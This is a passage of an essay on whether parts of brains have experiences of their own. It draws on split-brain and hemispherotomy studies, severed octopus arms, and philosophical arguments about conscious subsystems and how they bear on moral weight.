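Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the cerebellum has some faint experience of its own when air hits the eye. A volunteer then tells you that she never noticed any connection between the tone and the puff. By Bayes' rule, her answer should change your estimate only if it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other:

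new odds = old odds × P(her answer if the cerebellum feels) / P(her answer if it doesn't)

She would give the same answer whether or not her cerebellum feels anything, because she would have no access to its feelings. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her answer doesn't change your estimate of 10%. The same reasoning applies to the part of the brain that changed the startle reflex in people who couldn't say which stimulus was dangerous.

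This also affects the search for markers. Birch and colleagues say their marker has to be tested in humans, because only humans can confirm in words that they experienced something. When a person denies seeing a symbol, researchers classify the trial as unconscious. If part of the brain did experience the symbol, that classification is wrong. A marker based on many such trials would show what the speaking person experiences, which might not be everything the brain experiences.

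None of this makes it likely that the cerebellum feels anything. Someone who starts with an estimate of one in a million can keep it, since the volunteer's answer doesn't raise it either. Theories of consciousness are more useful here than reports about a single trial. If experience in people always occurs with activity that spreads across much of the cortex, then a patch of tissue whose activity can't spread is less likely to have experience. But that assumes the rule for the whole person also holds for the patch, and the only direct way to check would be to find a part of a brain that can report its own experience.

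## Separated hemispheres and octopus arms

Surgeons have separated the two hemispheres in some people with epilepsy, which may leave a part of the brain able to report independently. The left hemisphere usually controls speech. The right usually can't produce speech, but it controls the left hand, which can point, draw and pick things out.

The operation, callosotomy, cuts the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, to keep seizures from spreading. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews the well-known experiments on these patients. Each hemisphere receives signals mainly from the opposite hand and the opposite half of the visual field. Patients could name an object shown on the right. When it was shown on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the matching object with the left hand.

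One patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and he couldn't explain why. In another experiment, a digit appeared on his left and he guessed aloud what it was. His left hand pointed up or down to correct each guess until he said the right number. This looks like two people playing a guessing game, but de Haan and colleagues point out that it could also be one person who knows the number, has trouble saying it, and uses the game to find the word.

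*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer case, a woman identified as TJ. When researchers put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing. Yet when they touched a finger of that hand, she could show the place with her left thumb. She couldn't arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, which she blamed on her eyesight, but she then completed five of six block patterns with her left.

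So a spoken denial can be wrong about what another part of the same brain has registered. This was only a possibility for the cerebellum, which has no way to answer questions, but TJ answered with her left hand. Her answers show only that her right hemisphere processed the touch, and it is still possible that nothing in her experienced it.

### One perceiver or two

One hemisphere is apparently enough for consciousness, since people remain conscious after surgeons remove the other. Researchers disagree about whether a person with two separated hemispheres has two streams of experience. In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto and colleagues argue that the person has only one. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut between the hemispheres. As expected, neither patient could compare an object on the left with one on the right. But both could report the location, orientation and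 identity of things anywhere in the visual field, well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech. The same was true when they felt confident in their answers, and Pinto and colleagues take that confidence as a sign of conscious perception.

Other results are consistent with this. According to de Haan and colleagues, every patient tested so far could detect and locate a flash on either side. Patients can also judge whether two lines on opposite sides would meet, and whether two dots look like a single moving dot. They behave normally in daily life and say they feel unchanged, but that is weaker evidence because the report comes from the hemisphere that can talk.

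De Haan and colleagues discuss three ways in which a divided brain could still act as one:

- Connections below the cortex may carry some information across. The superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, receives signals from both hemispheres and sends signals to both.
- Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, especially the upper arm.
- One hemisphere may pick up small movements of the eyes or face that the other has caused. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) think this cross-cueing could explain Pinto and colleagues' results without a single conscious controller.

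None of these mechanisms shows how many perceivers there are. Two perceivers could coordinate their behaviour, and a single perceiver could have experiences that don't fit together, as when a film's sound is out of sync with its picture. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that a split-brain patient could combine information from the two sides deliberately but not automatically, and infers that the conscious mind stays whole. But cross-cueing would presumably also work better for slow, deliberate comparisons than for automatic ones.

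Bekir and colleagues compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely with a fourth, BT, who had about a centimetre of it left. The table gives correct answers out of the number of trials.

| Task | BT (1 cm left) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | – |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | – |
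| Show where a finger was touched, using the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Show where a finger was touched, using the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

The complete cuts produced the classic pattern, and Bekir and colleagues say they saw no sign of the unity that Pinto and colleagues reported. TJ's results support this claim well, but NR's are less clear. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which narrowly missed statistical significance, while BT's four out of five counted as a success. NR also built the block patterns and followed spoken commands with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks or because both his hemispheres have these abilities. Patients gave only spoken answers in the visual test, so it didn't show whether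 they could respond with either hand to things they saw on either side.

De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test. A patient would choose one of four options and imagine an activity that stands for it, while a scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two minds choosing independently would pick the same option about a quarter of the time, so frequent disagreement would be hard to explain if the patient had a single mind. Agreement would be weaker evidence for a single mind, because two hemispheres with the same past might prefer the same options.

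Theories of consciousness also differ on how many conscious subjects a split brain has. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information the parts of a system share, implies two. Recurrent processing theory allows for one, because it doesn't require the information to be integrated. Some philosophers think there are two subjects only during the experiments. Others consider a fractional number, such as one and a half. Nick Bostrom also explored this possibility by imagining a computer divided in two.

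### The last centimetre

BT's surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested. This left about a centimetre of fibres at the back, in the splenium. The splenium mainly connects visual areas, so researchers expected BT to integrate what he saw but not what he touched. But at least six years after the operation, he showed no sign of disconnection on any task.

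Brain scans gave the same result. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reports that activity in the two hemispheres was still widely coordinated in patients with some fibres left, including BT, and that only complete cuts caused sweeping disruption. In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), Michael Miller, one of the researchers, says that the corpus callosum has about 250 million fibres but that a small bundle is enough for full synchrony. The team suspects that BT's brain rerouted its signals through the remaining fibres. Some earlier patients with a similar remnant had partial deficits, but researchers tested them much sooner after surgery, and at least one may have had fewer fibres left.

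Miller also suggested that the back section may be all that a unified conscious experience needs. That goes further than the data, which are measurements of coordinated activity and shared information. Still, if so few fibres can keep two hemispheres coordinated, split-brain patients are a poor model for small regions of an intact brain, because those regions are still connected to the rest of it. The Conscious Subsystems hypothesis, that parts of a brain have experiences the reporting person can't access, therefore needs other evidence.

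### Rewards in a split brain

Callosotomy leaves the structures below the cortex intact, so it shouldn't cut the dopamine fibres that rise from the midbrain. The dopamine neurons on each side mainly supply their own hemisphere, but the two hemispheres share a body, and with it most of the events that count as good or bad. De Haan and colleagues cite scans of split-brain patients in which a taste on one side of the tongue activated the taste cortex in both hemispheres. Painful stimulation of one hand also activated a touch area on both sides.

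Each hemisphere should therefore get about half of the total reinforcement signal, at the same density as before the operation. If the surgery turns one subject into two, it doesn't do so by changing the amount of reinforcement.

The hemispheres could still learn different things from the same reward. Suppose a picture appears on a patient's left and a reward follows. The dopamine signal would reach both hemispheres, but the eligibility traces for the picture would be mostly in the right one, so by the three-factor rule most of the learning about the picture would happen there. Two patches of striatum can likewise receive the same signal and change in different ways, and explaining this doesn't require treating each patch as a separate subject.

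### Cortex cut off from everything else

A more drastic operation, hemispherotomy, isolates a diseased hemisphere or a large part of one. Surgeons use it for severe epilepsy, mostly in children. They cut the cortex's connections to the other hemisphere, the thalamus, the brainstem and the basal ganglia (which include the striatum). The isolated cortex stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply. In some patients it also still receives smell signals from the olfactory bulb.

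In 2020, Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", meaning conscious brain tissue that has no sensory input and no way to affect the body. Such tissue would have to generate any experience itself, as in a dream. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026), Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues list organoids and brains kept outside the skull as other candidates.

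All three later worked on *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), the first study to examine the electrical activity of isolated cortex in awake patients. Ten children had recordings from 19 scalp electrodes, once in the year before surgery and again between seven months and three years afterwards. They were 2 to 11 years old at the first recording. Seven had an entire hemisphere disconnected, and three had a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere disconnected. They lay awake during the recordings, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. The researchers removed all stretches with epileptic activity, which left at least three minutes from each recording.

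After surgery, slow waves of less than two cycles per second became prominent over the isolated cortex. To measure the balance between slow and fast activity, the researchers fitted a line to this relation:

P(f) ∝ f^b

Here P(f) is the power of the signal at frequency f, and b, the spectral exponent, is normally negative. The signal at 10 cycles per second has a tenth of the power it has at 1 cycle per second if b is −1, and a thousandth if b is −3. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity dominates, as in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

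The exponent became more negative over the isolated cortex in all ten children. It fell between the values for the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep in 44 healthy children recorded during a nap, while the connected hemisphere's exponent was closest to the value for wakefulness. The connected hemisphere had also lost its fibres to the other side, but its activity didn't slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slowing mainly to the loss of input from below the cortex.

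Activity in the isolated cortex only partly resembled sleep. It included no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children. Activity in the diseased cortex was already slightly slow before surgery, between that of wakefulness and light sleep.

Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that the pattern is consistent with absent or reduced consciousness. They cite a survey in which about 70% of reports from the deepest stage of sleep described no experience, so some sleepers with strong slow waves were having experiences. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can also have prominent slow waves while awake and conscious. Scalp recordings can miss small areas of wake-like activity, so the researchers recommend electrodes inside the skull, where doctors have a medical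 reason to place them. Another option is to stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its response is.

Their inference also relies on people who woke up and said whether they had been dreaming. The spectral exponent, like other markers of consciousness, may not apply to tissue that can never wake up and report. But the slow waves come with pauses in which many cortical neurons fall silent, and these pauses would interrupt the complex activity that is necessary for experience according to several theories. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's report, and it makes the finding fairly strong evidence against rich waking consciousness in the isolated cortex, but weaker evidence against faint or occasional consciousness.

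Brain scans have been more ambiguous. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) reports on two children. A computer program classified the activity in their isolated hemispheres as most like that of patients in a minimally conscious state. Bauer and colleagues scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy, and eight of them had enough undamaged tissue on the isolated side to analyse. In those eight hemispheres, the regions of the default-mode network, which become more active when people daydream or remember, were still active together. However, the usual opposition between this network and other areas was much weaker.

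Bauer and colleagues treat the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Even its necessity is doubtful, because Colombo and colleagues point out that people in psychedelic states have vivid experiences while the network is disrupted. They add that the network can persist under general anaesthesia and in coma, so finding it in isolated cortex is weak evidence of consciousness there.

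### Reinforcement signals in isolated cortex

The cuts that isolate the cortex from the brainstem also remove the dopamine, noradrenaline and serotonin that the brainstem supplies, so M in the three-factor rule should be close to zero. Synapses might still change under a Hebbian rule, which doesn't need M, but no signal would distinguish better changes from worse ones. Colombo and colleagues leave open whether the slow waves help to adjust connections.

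Blood still carries hormones and drugs to the isolated cortex. A stress hormone could in principle rise when something bad happens to the patient, but such changes usually take minutes, while most of the measured eligibility traces in the cortex and striatum last a few seconds at most, so the hormone would be a poor learning signal. Smell signals arrive faster in patients who keep the olfactory pathway, and researchers could test whether the isolated cortex responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar smells. But its activity can't change which smells it receives, so it can't learn from the consequences of what it does.

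If isolated cortex has experiences, they might still be pleasant or unpleasant. Nightmares are unpleasant even though nothing bad is happening to the sleeper, but they can't show that isolated cortex would have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, because a sleeper's cortex is still connected to the rest of the brain. The neuromodulators that carry reward and punishment signals also help keep the cortex awake, so if isolated cortex had no experiences, it would be hard to tell whether missing reinforcement or missing arousal was the cause.

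### What a severed octopus arm can do

Unlike isolated cortex, an octopus arm has its own sensors and muscles. *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2024) reports that the nerve cords of the arms together contain four times as many neurons as the central brain. If these neurons are divided equally among the eight arms, each arm has about half as many as the brain.

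The octopus's brain seems to leave much of the detail of movement to the arms. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* describes experiments in which researchers stimulated the brain's highest centres for controlling movement. Several arms made the same movement at once, and the researchers couldn't move one particular arm by itself. The brain apparently has no point-by-point map of the body and sends out general commands, which each arm carries out using what it senses locally.

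A severed arm keeps much of this ability. According to *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, it can still reach, probe, grip with its suckers and recoil from unpleasant stimuli. These movements closely resemble those of an arm on a living octopus. *Designing Brains for Pain* reports that a severed arm accepts a sardine but rejects one soaked in bitter quinine. In an attached arm, one part of the brain suppresses this rejection and another promotes it. The paper concludes that the rejection is a reflex and not evidence that octopuses feel pain. That may be true of the reflex, but it doesn't settle what the brain of an intact octopus feels.

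None of these experiments shows that an arm can learn by itself. The severed arms used responses they already had, and quinine is so bitter that an arm may not need to learn to respond to it. If a severed arm performed a skill the octopus had learned, that would show that the arm can perform the skill without the brain. But the octopus might have needed its brain to learn the skill, as monkeys did when they learned to change a spinal reflex for a reward of fruit juice.

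A better test would repeat Horridge's yoked experiment with two severed arms instead of headless insects. If the arm that had controlled its own shocks did better in the retest, and its starting position couldn't explain the difference, it would have learned from consequences without a brain. The arm has many more neurons than an insect's ganglion, but the cultures that played Pong show that many neurons don't guarantee much learning.

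### Rethink Priorities' estimates

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that an octopus might contain several selves, one for the central brain and one for each arm. If each arm could suffer separately, harming one octopus might harm nine subjects. Joe Gottlieb assessed Godfrey-Smith's idea for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that was comparing the moral importance of different species.

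Gottlieb puts the probability that a split-brain patient has two or more subjects at up to 0.1. He gives a probability of 0.025 that an octopus normally has nine subjects, and 0.035 to the weaker claim that extra subjects appear only in unusual situations, such as after amputation. If a normal octopus otherwise has one subject, and all nine would count equally, his estimate implies an average of 1 + 8 × 0.025 = 1.2 subjects per octopus.

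He assumes that each animal has one subject unless there is good evidence for more, that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter for welfare, and that a lot of complex behaviour happens without consciousness. An arm would therefore need a mind of its own, and that mind would have to be conscious and have experiences that feel good or bad. He sees some evidence for the first condition and none for the other two.

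The best argument for two subjects in a split brain doesn't carry over to octopus arms. Elizabeth Schechter, the philosopher who developed it, starts from evidence that either hemisphere can support consciousness, and there is no such evidence for an arm. She then argues that experiences a person can't use together belong to different subjects. Gottlieb doubts this second step even for people, because experiences might belong together although the person can't report them together.

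He also cites an experiment by Robyn Crook on pygmy octopuses. They groomed the spot where they had been injected with acetic acid until they got a local anaesthetic, and they preferred the chamber where they had received it. This is good evidence of pain in the whole animal. But Crook found that the brain processes the signals about the injury, so an octopus could feel pain *in* an arm without the arm feeling anything.

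Some of Gottlieb's other evidence is weaker. He mentions that people with spinal injuries pull their legs away from stimuli they say they can't feel, but those reports come only from the brain. He also uses patients in a vegetative state as examples of unconscious people who react to painful stimuli. A commenter, Ben Stewart, replied that brain scans show some of these patients can follow spoken instructions to imagine a game of tennis. Gottlieb agreed that the example was difficult.

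He says the arms show no trace conditioning and can't quickly reverse what they have learned. Some researchers treat these two abilities as signs of consciousness. The summary of his report cites no experiment that tested a severed arm for either ability, so it is safer to conclude that evidence is lacking than that the arms failed a test.

His conclusion therefore depends heavily on his starting assumption. Someone who began with a 20% chance that octopus arms are subjects would find only modest reasons here to lower it, since an arm that felt something would have no way to report it. There is a reasonable case for starting low, however. Another commenter argued that consciousness probably evolved to coordinate the whole body, and that separate subjects in one body would interfere with each other. Gottlieb replied that consciousness might be a by-product with little use of its own, in which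 case this argument would be much weaker.

The exact figures deserve less weight than the reasoning. Gottlieb arrived at the figures by imagining that he judged the same evidence ten, a hundred or a thousand times and estimating how often he would reach a different conclusion. That measures how settled his judgement is, not how likely it is to be true, because a person can make the same mistake every time.

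## Whether a human brain contains many smaller minds

An octopus has eight arms, so the dispute about them concerns at most nine subjects. Similar reasoning could imply a million subjects in a human brain. DanielLC pointed out in the Felicifia thread on 5 May 2013 that many circuits in a human brain are more complex than an insect's whole brain. Tomasik replied the next day that he had first heard this from Carl Shulman, who had raised it on Facebook the day before.

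If each of those circuits feels something, insects lose some of their numerical advantage over people. Tomasik estimated that a human brain has 10^11 neurons, a million times as many as a small insect's 10^5. He assumed 10^10 people and between 10^18 and 10^19 insects, and concluded that insects still had 1,000 times as many neurons in total. That figure uses his highest estimate of insect numbers, and his lowest gives 100 times as many. A week later he repeated the calculation for ants alone, using a separate estimate of their numbers, and found between one and ten times as many neurons as in humanity.

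### The argument from parity

These totals matter only if groups of neurons inside a human brain can feel things as an insect might. The argument that they can starts with two assumptions, that 100,000 neurons are enough for experience in an insect and that some part of a human brain can do everything those neurons do. Anyone who thinks the insect feels something but the part of the brain doesn't then needs to explain the difference.

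The part's inability to report its experiences is not a good explanation, because insects can't report theirs either. Shulman made this point in August 2013, after Tomasik had imagined a man who barely notices a pain in his knee. Shulman answered that "barely noticed" describes only what the man's speech can draw on. A separated right hemisphere can at least answer with the left hand, but smaller systems would be "more voiceless", as many animals are.

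Tomasik was inclined to count only the highest level of unified reflection, or whatever comes just before speech, as conscious. He accepted that this made insect consciousness more doubtful. If lower levels count, he wrote, that is "a pretty knock-down argument" for giving larger brains more weight. Shulman thought Tomasik was picturing a Cartesian theatre, a single place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience. Tomasik thought this was a good point, and compared the search for consciousness to emptying a gift box to find a ring, only to discover that the stuffing was the gift. But accepting the point left him unable to say where a mind ends.

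His essay on Reducing Suffering gives another reason to take lower levels seriously. If a computer brain combined recordings of 100 people's brain activity into one conscious report, the 100 people would still be conscious, so experience at one level doesn't have to disappear when a higher level sums it up. However, we already know that people are conscious, and we don't know that about a clump of neurons.

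### A million "insects" and one punch

In the same essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik treats a human brain of 10^11 neurons, as an example, as a million "insects" of 10^5 neurons each. At any moment some of them signal danger, others suppress those signals, and on average 100,000 are suffering. If somebody punches the person in the face, 200,000 suffer. The punch therefore adds 100,000 suffering "insects", not a million.

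Tomasik concludes that the suffering an injury adds grows with the 5/6 power of the number of "insects", since

(10^6)^(5/6) = 10^5

But we can't tell from one brain how suffering changes with brain size. If a punch added a tenth of the "insects" in any brain, it would also add 100,000 in a human, and suffering would grow in proportion to brain size. The table compares the two rules, using Tomasik's assumption elsewhere in the essay that a rat's brain contains 1,000 insect-like parts.

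| Brain | "Insects" | Added by an injury, 5/6 power | Added by an injury, always a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rat | 1,000 | 316 | 100 |
| Human | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The case of a real insect gives the power rule some support. If an insect suffers a tenth of the time and always suffers when injured, an injury adds 0.9 on average, which is close to the 1 in the table. But this share could fall from nine-tenths in an insect to one-tenth in a rat and then stay the same in every larger brain. The exponent also depends heavily on a number invented for an example that Tomasik calls contrived. If the punch had made 110,000 "insects" suffer instead of 200,000, the same method would give an exponent of 2/3.

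He gets a different answer when he compares whole lives. Over ten minutes, a real insect that suffers a tenth of the time has one minute of suffering, while a human brain with 100,000 "insects" suffering throughout has a million "insect"-minutes. Here suffering grows in direct proportion to the number of "insects", but only because he assumes that the parts of a human brain suffer as often as a free-living insect does. The distinction between an injury and a life is still useful, because preventing a punch removes only the suffering the punch would have added, whereas deciding whether an animal should exist involves all the suffering in its life.

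### Parts that pass on bad news

Tomasik also doubts that a brain's parts suffer whenever the whole animal does. When a rat injures itself, many of its brain's subsystems may pass along information as usual, while an injured insect's brain the size of one such subsystem would be responding to the injury. He illustrates this with two short imaginary programs, one for a small brain and one for a large brain. The small brain adds up heat, tissue damage and hunger, and the total is its suffering. The large brain averages three heat sensors, allows for noise, and sends results to memory and speech before it computes its suffering once, near the end.

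But the large brain in Tomasik's program also contains two lines of code that adjust local movement and feeding circuits before the program computes overall suffering. These lines send reinforcement signals to parts of the brain, and by DanielLC's criterion those parts would suffer. So the program supports Tomasik's objection only if reinforcement isn't enough for suffering.

The dopamine system raises a similar difficulty. An unexpectedly bad outcome can silence many dopamine neurons together, so patches across the striatum receive the signal at about the same time. If receiving this signal were enough for suffering, most of these patches would suffer whenever the animal had a bad surprise. If a patch suffered only when its synapses changed, far fewer would, because only recently active synapses have the eligibility traces needed for change. And if dopamine can drive learning in a circuit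 without producing any feeling, as the research on liking and wanting suggests, the spread of the signal is weak evidence of how many patches suffer.

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik says he cares more about a real insect than about a subroutine of the human brain with as many neurons, because the insect acts more independently, has more abilities of its own and has fewer redundant neurons. He compares a small brain to a start-up, where each employee matters a good deal, and a large one to a corporation with big specialised departments. He cites counts of 59 distinct behaviours in honeybee workers and 22 in North American moose. Such counts depend on how finely someone divides behaviours, but they do suggest that a large brain is not simply many insect brains joined together.

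His intuition about whole animals is even further from weighting them in proportion to their neurons. A human has about 10^5 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he feels that the human matters at most 100 times as much. That implies an exponent of at most 2/5, less than half of the 5/6 in the punch example.

### The Conscious Subsystems hypothesis

Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, assessed the Conscious Subsystems hypothesis for Rethink Priorities. The argument they consider for such hidden experiences has two premises:

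1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. A part that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.

It follows that some parts of a brain are conscious. To motivate the second premise, they use a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1978. A billion people in China, linked by two-way radios, take over the work of the neurons that control an artificial body. For an hour, the arrangement functions as your brain does. Functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the roles they play, seems to imply that the arrangement has your mental states. The people with the radios surely remain conscious too. Block took functionalism's implication as a reason to reject the view, but someone who accepts the implication accepts that a conscious whole can have conscious parts.

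Even small probabilities can then produce very large numbers of minds. In the following calculations, p is the probability that every assumption in the argument holds and S is the number of conscious parts if they do. If any assumption fails, the brain has one subject:

expected subjects = p × S + (1 − p) × 1

| Neurons per part | Probability of each assumption | p | Expected subjects in a human |
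|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million (a chicken's brain) | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.04 | 17 |
| 10,000 (a very small insect's brain) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.000125 | 1,076 |
| 10,000 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.008 | 68,801 |

The third probability in the last two rows is the probability that a human brain divides into conscious parts as small as 10,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, enough for 8.6 million such parts, so even a p of one in 8.6 million would double the expected number of subjects.

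In the same project, Gottlieb put the probability that all eight of an octopus's arms are subjects at no more than 0.025. The probability for each piece of human brain in the second row above is 200 times lower than that limit, yet the pieces add more than 1,000 expected subjects and the arms add at most 0.2, because there are far more pieces than arms. Unlike an octopus arm, a piece of human cortex has no sensors or muscles of its own.

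### What a part has to do

Parts of a brain seem to meet some theories' conditions for consciousness. Global workspace theory, for instance, associates consciousness with information that the brain broadcasts to many of its subsystems. Michael St. Jules, one of the three researchers, argued in 2020 that a part of the brain can also broadcast information to its own smaller parts. The theory would then imply that this part is conscious too, unless there is something special about broadcasting to the whole brain.

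Fischer and colleagues answer that such arguments often confuse two kinds of theory. Some theories identify what reliably happens in people's brains when they report an experience, while others try to explain why experience exists at all. Even if broadcasting accompanies reported experience in people, it doesn't follow that anything that broadcasts is conscious. They give the example of electrons, which influence other particles that influence them in turn. In the abstract, this resembles recurrent processing, in which brain areas send signals back and forth, but nobody has found that these particle interactions accompany reports of experience.

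This is a fair warning, but it applies to insects too, since they can't report experiences any more than a piece of cortex can. The case for experience in insects therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as flexible learning. If a part of a brain shows nothing similar, there is less evidence for experience in that part than in insects, which weakens the parity argument but doesn't show that the part feels nothing.

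Their functionalist argument goes further. A fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons by their figure, so a human brain has more than 400,000 times as many. But under functionalism, a state is conscious if it has the right relations to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour, so having 200,000 neurons isn't enough. A fly's brain evolved to keep the fly alive, and a state that plays the role of pain in it would typically follow damage, compete with the fly's other needs and lead to escape. A piece of human visual cortex with as many neurons evolved to make a small contribution to vision, and it gets its input from other parts of the brain and sends its output to still others.

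Extra neurons can make perception sharper, distinguish more categories or integrate more inputs, rather than repeat a whole mind. Fischer and colleagues add that some functions that may be necessary for feeling, such as selective attention, probably occur only a few times in a brain, because they combine information from many places.

The argument is convincing against counting the minds in a brain by dividing up its neurons, but less convincing against the general idea that parts of a brain can be conscious. Fischer and colleagues stress that no fly-sized part of a human brain is likely to do exactly what a fly's brain does, but the whole human brain doesn't do exactly that either. If pain in flies and people can share a loosely defined role, some parts of a brain might fill it too. A severed spinal cord comes closer to filling it than most of the cortex does, despite having far fewer neurons,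 because it receives painful input directly and moves a leg in response. Its inflexible learning is still a reason to doubt that it feels pain.

Under the functional test, whether part of a brain is conscious also depends on what lies outside that part. Suppose surgeons built a working copy of a fly's brain inside a human brain and connected it so that its signals had nothing to do with flying, feeding or escape. The copy could have exactly the same internal activity as a fly's brain and still fail the test. Some philosophers find it odd that outside connections could determine whether something has experiences. It seems less odd that the *meaning* of a signal depends on outside circuits, as it does in the fly's memory compartments.

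### The brain with one neuron missing

You would still be conscious if you lost one neuron, so the rest of your brain is enough for consciousness. That part already exists within your whole brain. If it is conscious now, you share your head with another subject almost identical to you. If it isn't, removing the neuron would make it conscious without changing its structure. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* uses cases like this to argue against the view that the mind is purely physical. It also argues that the most promising ways of avoiding extra subjects still leave things that differ only trivially from conscious beings and have similar moral significance.

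If such parts count separately, their number becomes absurd. A brain of 86 billion neurons contains 86 billion parts that lack one neuron, and about 3.7 × 10^21 that lack two. *Counting consciousnesses* (2022), a blog post that describes its theory as half-baked, compares overlapping minds to the overlapping triangles in a puzzle picture. It concludes that sperm whales might have exponentially more consciousnesses than all other animals combined. If every possible group of neurons counted, each additional neuron would double the number of groups, so adding one neuron to a whale's brain would matter as much as all the neurons already there.

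A sensible reply is that the brain and the brain minus one neuron may both be conscious, but that adding their pain together would count the same pain twice. The calculations above avoid this problem by dividing the brain into parts that don't overlap. Less strict rules would allow some overlap. If A, B and the system they form together are all conscious, one rule would count any two of them but not all three. Another would group parts that overlap heavily and count one from each group. With suitable limits, the number of minds would grow no faster than the number of neurons. But these rules are designed to keep the total reasonable, and no fact about the brain seems to support one over the others.

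Forbidding conscious systems to overlap would cause trouble for the best-supported example of a conscious part of a brain, the hemisphere. People who have lost one hemisphere still report experiences, so a hemisphere seems to satisfy the first premise. But the remaining hemisphere produces these reports together with the midbrain and other deep structures. If each hemisphere forms a conscious system in an intact brain, the two systems share those structures and so overlap.

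A brain may not contain an exact number of minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* that on many naturalistic views there could be 7/8 of a subject, 1.34 subjects, or an indeterminate number between one and seventeen. We can't imagine being 1.34 subjects, but they don't think this shows it is impossible, because asking us to imagine it may assume that it feels one definite way. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* explains why this is a problem for utilitarians, who need to know whose happiness and suffering to add up.

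Shulman suggested a way to depend less on the count. In the Tomasik thread, he gave a value X to each organism and a value Y to each small neural structure:

total value = Z × X + N × Y

Z is the number of organisms and N is the total number of structures they contain. If X and Y are equal, a million structures have a value of 1,000,001 in one brain and 2,000,000 in a million separate creatures, so separating them completely only about doubles the total. Tomasik objected that this choice of X and Y makes neurons dominate the total from the start. For individuals to matter about as much, the ratio of X to Y would have to roughly equal the number of structures in an average organism. The formula helps show what people disagree about, but it can't determine the values of X and Y.

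### Whether a conscious whole can have conscious parts

A simple way to reject the second premise is to say that conscious things never contain other conscious things. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this an anti-nesting principle, and names Hilary Putnam and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi as its prominent defenders. According to Tononi's integrated information theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. If that system is the whole person, none of the person's parts is conscious.

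Most of this debate is about groups of people. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists, who think consciousness is physical, should accept that rabbits are conscious and that very different aliens could be. He thinks the United States, with its citizens as parts, meets the same standards for consciousness. An anti-nesting principle, on which a conscious thing can't have conscious parts, would avoid this conclusion because the citizens are conscious.

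But the principle has strange results of its own. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, imagines a group of voters close to the point at which the group would become conscious in place of its members. One more vote could then end every member's experience, though nothing important had changed in anyone's head. He objects that beings with similar behaviour, self-reports, abilities and evolutionary histories shouldn't differ in whether they are conscious.

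A narrower principle may avoid some of these results. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, says that a whole can't be conscious if it has conscious parts that stand in a certain functional relation to it. This still allows some conscious wholes to have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that it isn't clear that the principle rules out consciousness even in real groups of people.

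Because we know that the whole person is conscious, Kammerer's principle implies that the person has no conscious parts that stand in the forbidden relation. Other parts might still be conscious. This is a coherent way to deny that the brain contains many conscious subsystems, but it needs an explanation of why that relation prevents consciousness. The principle is also weak evidence about whether a patch of cortex is conscious, because philosophers adopted it largely to avoid concluding that countries are conscious.

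### Hidden feelings without hidden people

A feeling that a person can't report may still be that person's own rather than another subject's. Shiller, in *Hidden Qualia* (2016), argues that what it is like to be us may include experiences that we can't detect by introspection. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Derek Shiller, January 24, 2017* (2017) compares this with vision, where the edges of our view seem to be in colour although our eyes don't sample colour there. In the same conversation, Shiller separates this claim from the idea of several subjects in one brain, though he thinks that two subjects best explain split-brain cases.

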